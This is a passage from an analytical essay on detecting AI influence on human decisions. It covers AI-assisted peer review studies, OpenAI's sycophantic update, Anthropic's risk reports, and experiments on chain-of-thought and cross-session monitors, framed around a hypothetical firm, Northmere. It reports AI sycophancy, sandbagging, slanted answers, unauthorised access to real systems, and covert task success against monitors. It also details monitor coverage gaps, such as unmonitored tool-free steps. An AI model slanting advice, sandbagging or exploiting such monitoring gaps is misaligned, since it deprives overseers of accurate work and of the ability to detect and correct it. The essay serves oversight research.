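The researchers collected reviews from the 2018 to 2022 editions of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all written before the release of ChatGPT. They then had an AI model review papers under the conference's own instructions. They counted how often each adjective occurred in each collection and used the counts to calculate P(*x*) and Q(*x*), the probabilities of a sentence *x* in human and in AI text. If a fraction α of a conference's sentences is AI text, the probability of *x* is (1 − α)P(*x*) + αQ(*x*). They estimated α by choosing the value that made the conference's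 actual sentences most probable.

Suppose an adjective occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 30 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it occurs in 3.9 of every 1,000 sentences in a conference's reviews, about 10% of the sentences are AI text, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. Yet 97% of the AI sentences don't contain the word, and people wrote nearly a quarter of the sentences that do, so the word is weak evidence about any one reviewer.

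Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions, and its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportion. The best classifier of individual texts that they tried had errors of up to 11.2 points. They estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 10.6% of sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. For the last ICLR before ChatGPT, the estimate was 1.6%, which is roughly the method's error when there is no AI text. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant rise.

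Light proofreading by ChatGPT barely changed the estimate, but the estimate rose when ChatGPT expanded a reviewer's outline into full paragraphs. A high estimate therefore doesn't mean that reviewers delegated their judgement. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, reviews whose writers had little confidence in their assessment, and reviews that most resembled others of the same paper. Liang and colleagues made no causal claim about these patterns.

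The method requires samples of both kinds of text. Northmere could use documents from before it introduced the assistant as its human sample, but it wouldn't have a sample of slanted answers, because it wouldn't know what the slant was. The method also measures only how much AI text there is, not which conclusion that text favours.

### Scores and borderline papers

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examined whether AI assistance in peer reviews affected decisions. The researchers ran a commercial detector on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024. After subtracting the detector's false alarm rate on older reviews, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews had AI assistance. This is compatible with the 10.6% from Liang and colleagues because their figure is a share of sentences, and an AI-assisted review can also contain sentences that the reviewer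 wrote.

When a paper had both AI-assisted and human reviews, the AI-assisted ones scored it 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. To estimate the effect on acceptance, Russo Latona and colleagues paired each of about 2,600 papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar subject that had only human reviews and the same scores except for one review. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Where the other reviewers' scores averaged between 5 and 6, around the threshold for acceptance, the difference was 4.9 percentage points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%.

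If AI assistance caused the difference, it changed the outcome for about 80 of those 2,600 papers. The conference accepted about 2,260 papers in total. An area chair handling one of the 80 would have seen a single slightly generous review. As in the voting model, the small shift would have mattered mostly in close decisions.

But it is hard to be confident that AI assistance was the cause. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. A reviewer short of time may use AI and also avoid a harsh score that would need defending. That reviewer might have given the same score without AI.

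*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) shows how aggregate comparisons can mislead. In ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews, by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.25 points for other papers. When the comparison was limited to reviews of the same paper, the gap between these two effects fell from 0.38 to about 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

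The researchers also looked at the summaries that area chairs write to justify a decision. With reviewers' scores held constant, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the summary was AI-assisted. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews and asked it to decide, it accepted only 19% of papers, while the conference had accepted 47%. The higher odds therefore probably didn't come from area chairs copying a model's decisions. Area chairs may have been more likely to use AI for papers they already wanted to accept.

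### Conference trials with random assignment

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at ICLR 2025 that used random assignment to control for differences between reviewers. About half of some 45,000 reviews were randomly made eligible for feedback from an AI system. The system, which wasn't given the reviewers' scores, prompted them to be more specific, pointed out passages they might have missed and flagged unprofessional remarks. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group.

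The feedback had no significant effect on average changes in scores. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% for the rest, which was also not a significant difference. But even with more than 11,500 papers, the margin of error on that difference is nearly two percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a rise of three points. Acceptance is also a noisy outcome. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, in which two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers.

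*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of rules about AI use, run with the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. Some reviewers had to work without AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, a random tenth went only to reviewers under the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of those in the permissive group, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews in the permissive group were about 7% longer.

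This comparison is between two rules that many reviewers broke. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one forbidden use. A detector classified about 59% of sampled reviews of papers randomly switched to the ban as human-written, compared with 37% for the permissive group. By this measure, the ban reduced AI involvement by only about 22 percentage points.

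The result is still relevant to the 2024 estimate that each AI-involved review raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1 points. With nearly four reviews per paper, the 22-point gap means that papers in the permissive group had about 0.8 more AI-involved reviews each. If the estimate held in 2026, that group's acceptance rate should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was half a point lower, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. This is moderate evidence against an effect that large in 2026, although the detector is imperfect and reviewers may have used AI differently by then.

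Northmere would have a similar problem if it banned the assistant in half its teams to measure a slant. Staff who used it anyway would make the two halves more alike, so the company would measure only part of the effect. NeurIPS designed its 2026 trial to observe AI use more directly. Volunteer reviewers work on each paper either unaided or with one of two versions of an AI model built into the reviewing website. The website logs the reviewers' questions and the model's answers. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them.

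The AAAI-26 conference ran a pilot that gave every paper in full review an AI-generated review, so there is no comparison group for estimating the effect on decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, in a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria. This preference is some evidence of quality, but people could also prefer reviews from a biased assistant.

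### Changes in what texts argue

AI can also change the position that a text takes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two ways.

In a user study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 of them could use an AI model as they wished, and about half of these had it generate much of the text. The proportion of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was.

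The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Only 27 participants were heavy users, and another AI model classified each essay's position.

The second analysis avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after feedback from an expert. They then had three AI models from different companies revise the same first drafts with the same feedback. The students made small changes that moved their essays in various directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving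 cars". In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku turned this doubt into a condition for going ahead, writing that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

Abdulhai and colleagues describe the common direction as support for self-driving cars. Their evidence is mainly examples, because the measure they applied to all 86 essays combines changes in style with changes in meaning. The models also worked alone, whereas a writer who saw the new conclusion could have changed it back. Still, an unintended slant could plausibly reach Northmere's documents this way, because a researcher who asks the assistant to tidy a paragraph of objections may not check whether they are still objections.

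Abdulhai and colleagues then examined reviews for ICLR 2026, about 21% of which a detector had classified as AI-generated. They compared reviews of some 9,000 papers that each had one fully human and one fully AI-generated review. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were one point higher on average, and those reviews focused less on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility and scalability. The change in criteria may matter more than the higher scores, because adding a point to every paper leaves the ranking the same, while a preference for scalable work favours some kinds of research over others.

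ICLR (2026) dealt with AI-generated reviews one at a time. It ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had classified as entirely AI-generated, so they could consider this when judging a review's quality. The AI reviews may have carried less weight as a result. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, but a higher average AI score only 71% of the time. This could also mean that AI scores were worse at separating good papers from bad ones.

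### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A developer can change a model's behaviour for all of its users in a day. In April 2025, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company released an update that made one of its models much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks:

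| Check before release | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | They focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
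| Test for sycophancy | There was none in the release process |

OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers despite the experts' vague unease. It later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

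The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the result clearly went against the company's own specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

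This is good evidence that an unintended shift can reach every user despite a developer's checks, but weaker evidence that developers would quickly catch a slant like Northmere's. Users could recognise extreme flattery in a single conversation and complain. A slant also differs from sycophancy because it consistently favours one side rather than whoever is asking.

Users' approval would be a poor safeguard in either case. It counted in the update's favour in the small trial, and training had rewarded the model for earning it.

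### Analysing conversations without reading them

Developers can look for patterns across conversations without having employees read them all. Anthropic's system, Clio, uses AI models to turn private conversations into summaries of what groups of people are doing. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describes the main steps. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, usually of what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions, summarises each group and discards groups with too few users or conversations, for example fewer than 50. A model then grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. The original system also arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

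*Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could still get through if several steps failed in the same way, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic audits the protections regularly.

Some of these protections would make a slant harder to find. If 40 people at Northmere asked the assistant to compare the two research directions, the system might discard the group as too small. A description of users' requests also leaves out what the assistant recommended, so an analyst would have to request that separately. If the model that writes the descriptions has the same slant as the assistant, it may describe a slanted comparison as balanced.

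*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also used a privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be disempowering people. In some conversations, it confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or passed definitive moral judgement on someone who wasn't there. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe potential for disempowerment occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but was more common in those about relationships and lifestyle. It became more frequent over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment.

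The higher ratings fit OpenAI's experience with the thumbs-up signal. We can infer little about slants from the low rate, because the study counted conversations that were worrying on their own. The study also measured the potential for harm in consumer conversations, so it doesn't show how often people's judgement actually suffered, or how often this happens at work.

### Cause, intent and the missing baseline

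Records of real use can show that something changed, but several causes often fit the same change. The rise in disempowerment potential could come from new models, new users or existing users bringing more personal problems to Claude. A developer could test whether the models were responsible by giving old and new models the same questions. Distinguishing an influx of new users from a change in existing users would require following the same users over time, which is harder for a system designed not to identify them.

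Intent is harder still to establish from a model's answers alone. OpenAI could explain the sycophancy because it knew how it had trained the model, but outsiders had to guess. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the rollback, and looked for differences that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the instructions to reduce the problem, so some of those differences may have been part of the fix.

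Observation also rarely shows what people would have concluded without AI. Peer review allows an unusually good comparison because several people judge the same paper and there are years of reviews from before ChatGPT. But nobody knows the correct score for a paper. A reviewer who gave a paper an extra 0.14 points after using AI may have been too generous, or may have understood it better. At Northmere, a single head of department sets each annual budget, and nobody sets a second one without the assistant for comparison.

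People who work without AI are also becoming harder to find. In a sample of ICML reviews for which AI was banned, the detector classified only 52% as human-written, even though reviewers knew the conference could reject their own papers if it caught them using AI. A company that encourages its staff to use AI would find it even harder to measure a baseline.

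## What AI developers report about monitoring their internal models

Only an AI developer can read its own staff's conversations with its internal assistant. Anthropic has published a series of risk reports that describe how it monitors its models. In the first, a pilot from October 2025, Anthropic found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a later catastrophe. Three further assessments followed in 2026.

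| 2026 assessment | Main models | Honest mistakes included? | Pathways to harm | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Eight | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | No | Six | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | No | Eight | Low |

### The threat model and its pathways

All three assessments define the threat as a model using its access to manipulate or tamper with an organisation's systems or decision-making. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) counted harm from dangerous goals and from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. An accidental slant at Northmere could fit that definition, but it fits the April one less well because a slightly uneven literature summary is hardly a self-evidently undesirable action.

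Anthropic's August definition of misalignment concerns what happens inside the model. The blogger thezvi quotes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*: a computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable, and if it could influence the model's output. The definition suits cases where an assistant deliberately slants its answers, because it can apply even when every answer looks harmless. But Anthropic concedes that fully understanding a computation might require tools that don't exist yet.

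Anthropic then analyses specific pathways to harm. In April these were diffuse sandbagging on safety research, targeted undermining of that research, hidden weaknesses in code, poisoned training data, escape from the company's servers, and an unmonitored copy of the model running inside the company. The February and August reports add undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions within major governments.

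None of the reports lists gradual persuasion of the company's own staff as a separate pathway. This omission is odd because the threat model includes decision-making and two of the reports have a pathway for government decisions. In the April assessment, Anthropic mentions social engineering only as a contributing factor. For example, a model that had tampered with an experiment might convince researchers that a suspicious result was expected and not worth investigating.

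Anthropic doesn't claim that its list of risk pathways is complete, but argues that the listed pathways, together with others that involve similar risks and respond to similar safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk. thezvi objects that a company designs its defences with the listed threats in mind, so success against those threats is weak evidence that the defences would stop an unlisted one. Whether Anthropic's argument covers persuasion of staff depends largely on whether the safeguards against the most similar listed pathway would also work against slanted answers.

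### Diffuse sandbagging

The nearest pathway is diffuse sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks. Anthropic's examples include buggy code, fake data and needlessly slow experiments. Two other examples are quite close to what happens at Northmere: proposing unpromising lines of research and giving false conclusions on questions where the model's judgement is influential.

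In April, Anthropic rated four safeguards against this pathway. It rated the model's apparent lack of motive and the staff's habit of checking its work "moderate", and monitoring "weak". A model can take easy opportunities to seem incompetent without writing down any reasoning about them, which leaves a monitor nothing to detect. Mythos Preview also seemed better than earlier models at keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning. These problems apply at least as much to a slant in the model's work, which doesn't produce errors.

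The fourth safeguard, also rated "weak", is training. Anthropic trains its models on many coding and machine-learning tasks with checkable results, so a model that underperforms on them loses reward. Anthropic expects some of this effect to carry over to experimental safety research. It probably carries over less to advice on which of two long research programmes to pursue, because nobody can score that advice when the model gives it.

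For targeted undermining, where a model takes a few well-chosen harmful actions, Anthropic rated monitoring "moderate", but it expects monitoring to be less effective for parts of research such as suggesting hypotheses and interpreting results. Such work makes up most of what Northmere's assistant does. A reviewer can check a program against what it is supposed to do, but has no comparable standard for which hypothesis a researcher should have heard about first or how much weight a failed replication deserves.

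### How much the monitors read

Anthropic's main monitoring system reviews records of internal use after the fact. As of April, it used two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. One read only the model's output, including its written reasoning, and the other also read the prompt. Coverage depended heavily on whether the model was using tools to run commands or act on other software, and on whether it was working inside one of the company's common agent programs.

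| Internal use in April 2026 | Monitor that reads output only | Monitor that also reads prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common agent programs | All output with written reasoning, for most users | 25% of exchanges in which the model takes an action |
| Other use with signs of tools | 5% of output with written reasoning | 0.2% |
| Extra sample of all traffic | None | 0.02% |

The second monitor also read everything that the first one flagged. Agents take many actions per run, so the 25% sample reached most of the work in the common agent programs. But if Northmere used the same system and a researcher asked for a literature summary in an ordinary conversation without tools, the second monitor would read about one such exchange in 5,000.

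The second monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, and the next stage discarded 95% of those flags, leaving about five for every 10,000 exchanges monitored. Software then summarises the remaining cases and picks out the most worrying, and researchers read about 50 full records a week.

The filter's priorities affect which flagged incidents people see. On two occasions Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through this system, probably because the filter emphasised the high-risk pathways. The filter could also screen out a form of manipulation that isn't on the list of pathways, even if a monitor had flagged it.

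By August, thezvi reports, Anthropic had upgraded the second monitor to Claude Opus 4.8 and was leaving some non-coding use unmonitored. It also excluded steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous. That is reasonable for theft or sabotage, which a model needs tools to carry out. But a model can nudge someone with text alone, and thezvi points out that attempts to persuade the user would presumably not be monitored. Anthropic logs most of the unmonitored non-coding use, so someone could still analyse it later.

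The monitors are themselves Claude models, so they might cover for the model they watch. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. During training and testing, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key settings, a substantial minority of them chosen without relying on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the Claude graders had missed, which is decent evidence against deliberate collusion. It is weaker evidence against a shared slant, because the researchers might not notice it either.

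### Catching a repeated offender once

Anthropic argues that a model that misbehaves at all would probably do so more than once, and that monitoring would then be likely to find evidence of it. Detecting one case could be enough, because staff would then search for similar cases and undo the damage.

A monitor is more likely to catch a model that makes repeated attempts, provided that each attempt is recognisable on its own. If the monitor has a 10% chance of catching each of 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one. Even a mediocre monitor is therefore useful against a model that keeps trying to steal its own weights.

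For nudges, the chance that a monitor flags at least one attempt overstates the chance of detecting the manipulation. Suppose a monitor at Northmere reads 1,000 slanted summaries and has a 1% chance of flagging each one, the same rate as for ordinary traffic. It will almost certainly flag at least one, and probably about ten. But it would also flag about ten of 1,000 fair summaries, and a person who read either set would find nothing wrong. Repetition therefore makes a flag more likely but doesn't make the flagged summary stronger evidence of manipulation.

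Anthropic excludes sandbagging from the argument, along with threats "that don't require malign code". Persuasion requires no code, so the argument doesn't cover slants and isn't evidence that monitoring would reveal one.

thezvi doubts the argument even for the threats it covers. To count as a catch, dangerous misbehaviour has to look different from the kinds that a company already detects and tolerates. Anthropic is less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear route to a major incident, and it warns that its investigations may miss subtle misalignment when there is no unambiguous evidence. If an analyst at Northmere did notice that one summary was kinder to behavioural testing, the likeliest response would be to correct the summary.

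### Whether harmful sandbagging would show

Anthropic also argues that researchers would notice harmful sandbagging in the quality of Claude's work. To stay hidden, a sandbagging model would have to make errors in safety research no more frequent or severe than people would expect from its performance elsewhere. The argument is weaker for a slant, because slanted answers can still be good work.

That comparison gives the company a baseline for the quality of the assistant's work. If the assistant wrote twice as many bugs for the safety department as for the product teams, somebody could count them and ask why. The comparison gives no baseline for which research directions the assistant recommends, because Northmere's product teams don't choose between interpretability and behavioural testing. The company therefore can't use their conversations to estimate how often a fair assistant would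 recommend each.

Poor-quality work can sometimes bias results in one direction. Anthropic lists simple errors that make a safety technique look less promising than it is among the common mistakes staff have learned to expect from Mythos Preview. Such errors might lean this way because a bug in a new technique is more likely to stop it working than to make it work better. If interpretability at Northmere depended on more new code than behavioural testing did, equally careless work on both could make interpretability look worse. Nobody would have intended this slant, and staff could correct for it only if they knew about it.

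Anthropic's staff know about the risk of manipulation, which is an advantage, but the company expects their checks to weaken as models become more reliable and give people less reason to doubt them. thezvi accepts that deliberate sandbagging would probably be caught in time, but doubts that this is true of poor work caused by something like a lack of motivation. An unintended slant is similar in that the model would have no hidden plan for anyone to discover.

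### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised the risk rating in August after several incidents in cybersecurity tests, and the increase had little to do with influence over staff. On 30 July, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The models could reach the internet because an outside company's test environment had been set up wrongly. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

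Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains that the incidents had made the company less certain, so it raised the rating, though it still believed its arguments probably supported a lower one. thezvi disagrees and is inclined to call the risk "medium".

The incidents bear on whether a company would notice trouble. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the test that led to the three intrusions, and Anthropic found out only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The comparison with everyday internal use is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic's main monitoring system doesn't cover most tests. Still, the company had the evidence for some time without knowing it, even though an intrusion into a real website is easy to recognise once someone reads the record. A slant in a model's output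 would be harder to find in the same logs.

Many of the August arguments depend on the claim that Anthropic's models are probably bad at acting covertly. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to do better than Mythos Preview on some of the company's tests of covert ability, and Anthropic thought its stronger monitor made up for only part of the improvement. In one test, with written reasoning switched off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected 22% of the time against the new monitor, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview against the old one. With reasoning switched on, Mythos 5.1's rate was about 14%, slightly below Mythos Preview's 15%. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.1 wasn't significantly better at undermining the company's oversight than Mythos Preview had been when first deployed, and left its assessment of each pathway unchanged. The models' capabilities have also become harder to measure. For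 Model 2, Axios quoted Anthropic as being less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

These tests measure whether a model can complete a hidden task while a monitor looks for it. Subtly favouring one research programme requires much less secrecy, so a model's poor results are good evidence that it couldn't carry out a complicated theft, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't slant its work in this way.

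In September, Anthropic also wrote that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging and no long-running strategic deception. The finding about deception is mildly reassuring, but the one about sandbagging is less so, because in April the company had rated its monitoring for sandbagging as "weak".

### What outside reviewers have checked

Anthropic gives some outsiders more evidence than it publishes, and METR has the most documented access. METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which covered the same eight pathways as the company-wide report in February. That report excluded threats in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role, such as tampering with an assistant's instructions.

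METR had access to unpublished material when it reviewed the February chapter on automated research: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers can't see. Its review is therefore more useful than an endorsement from someone who has read only the published text, though readers still have to trust METR about the unpublished evidence.

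METR has also tested Anthropic's systems directly. One of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring system and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic already knew of weaknesses more severe than any of these.

Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR assessed how far the model could automate AI research. METR had ten business days to test the model, with access to its written reasoning, but relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks. A model that falls well short of that standard can still write the literature summaries used to set a research budget.

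This kind of access helps an outside reviewer judge whether a company's arguments follow from its evidence. It is less useful for finding a slant in the assistant, because the slant may already have influenced the evidence. If employees use the assistant to write the internal review or answer the reviewer's questions, the assistant helps shape what the reviewer is told. The August report also includes a review of the report by Claude. According to thezvi, Claude used it to raise a concern about whether the company's alignment tests were still reliable. That doesn't look like an attempt to reassure everyone, but a review by the assistant can't settle whether the assistant is slanted.

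Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it hadn't.

Redwood Research has criticised risk reports, saying they need to address misalignment that spreads while models are in use. Tests before release would have trouble finding this kind of misalignment. In its September assessment, Anthropic mostly tested the model itself rather than particular products, and drew on only a limited period of internal use. An assistant might give balanced answers in those tests and become biased three months later.

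### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's roadmap for controlling its models has an entry on "decision sabotage", which comes closer to naming this threat than Anthropic's pathways do. But a roadmap mostly sets out threats and defences, so it doesn't show how much internal advice anyone reads.

OpenAI's most useful disclosure on this subject is its account of how the sycophantic ChatGPT update got past its checks. Outsiders would learn more about unintended slants from a similar account of an internal assistant than from an overall risk rating. thezvi describes later failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. In thezvi's view, most of the harm was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training pipeline and, in effect, to safety research. This is a reason to be wary of threat models that focus on intentional harm.

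### Legal duties on internal use

Two sets of rules apply to internal use, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that covers both. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025. It requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must address risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

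The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A slanted research budget would be hard to describe as a single incident. The act also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This duty might cover a deliberate slant against interpretability, if the company discovered it, but it wouldn't cover an accidental one, which involves no deception.

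The other is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and mentions "high-stakes decision-makers" as possible targets. Northmere's head of department could arguably be one. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

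These duties mostly take effect when a company puts a model on the European market, so a model like Anthropic's Model 2 is a difficult case. A non-binding recital that guides interpretation of the AI Act exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Under the recital's next sentence, models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

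## Tests of monitors that read one conversation and monitors that pool many

Most monitoring that developers describe judges one transcript at a time. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning might reveal why the model favoured one option, even when the answer looks fair.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, measured how often this succeeds, though they tested influence on AI models' answers rather than on people's opinions. Seven reasoning models did a task, such as choosing between two flights, and then did it again with an irrelevant detail in the request, such as a passing remark about one airline's labour practices. In the explicit version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. In the implicit version, the request included the detail but no instruction about it. A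 monitor running on GPT-5 then read the model's reasoning and judged whether the detail had affected the answer.

When the models chose between two options, the monitor detected an average of 62% of the changed answers if the influence was explicit and 16% if it was implicit. Detection fell from 60% to 19% on hard multiple-choice questions and from 68% to 57% on ratings of things like essays and job applicants. It barely changed, from 94% to 93%, when the models chose software libraries for a program, because they usually discussed the detail openly.

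The monitor's task was easier than it would be at Northmere, because the monitor was told exactly which detail to look for. When Duzan and Stickland gave it reasoning from requests without the detail but told it the detail had been there, it wrongly reported an influence at most 3% of the time. They also tried five versions of the monitor, using models from three companies and different instructions. Counting a case as detected if any of the five flagged it raised the detection rate only from 16% to 27%. The versions mostly missed the same cases, which suggests that the reasoning often contained little evidence of the influence.

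Detection improved when a model had to work through several steps to connect the detail to one of the options. On the details that allowed this, it rose from 12% to 51%, presumably because the models wrote the steps down. But a model can lean towards behavioural testing without working anything out.

These results suggest that the source of a slant affects how visible it is. If an employee added a line to the assistant's standing instructions, the assistant might well mention it in its reasoning, as the models often did in the explicit cases. A slant from training is more like the implicit cases. A misaligned model fits neither kind of case well, because the models in the experiment had no aim of their own to hide.

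Models can also fail to disclose influences that come from their own training. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that their estimate was biased. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Many of the effects were small, and some tasks were artificial. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly on Claude models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking companies. They found the bias by comparing many answers to requests that differed only in the company's name. A single answer could not have revealed it, because each probability was a plausible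 forecast.

### Three systems that pool conversations

Pooled monitoring combines weak signals from many transcripts before judging. Three systems from 2026 use it to catch people who split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works across user accounts as requests arrive. It takes in each new request along with the conversation so far, and processes it in four steps:

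1. An ordinary single-conversation monitor gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses this to place the request in the nearest cluster of earlier ones, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. The cluster stores its suspicious transcripts, without duplicates.
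4. If the request is suspicious enough, or the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the evidence from several accounts together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The fourth step rarely runs, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. Brown and colleagues hid 50 simulated attacks among harmless coding and web conversations, with either ten or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but longer activity within one conversation soon stopped making a flag more likely. This is good evidence that the sessions together contained information that no single session did.

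A simpler idea is to have one model look for a pattern in the complete record. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared this with two alternatives on 54 synthetic scenarios, each with about 20 sessions and a written policy for what the AI agent may do. An attack runs through 26 of the scenarios, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack when sessions are read together. The same Claude model judged each session alone, the full log, or a selection of up to 50 messages. A separate program selected these messages as they arrived, keeping those it ranked as most surprising.

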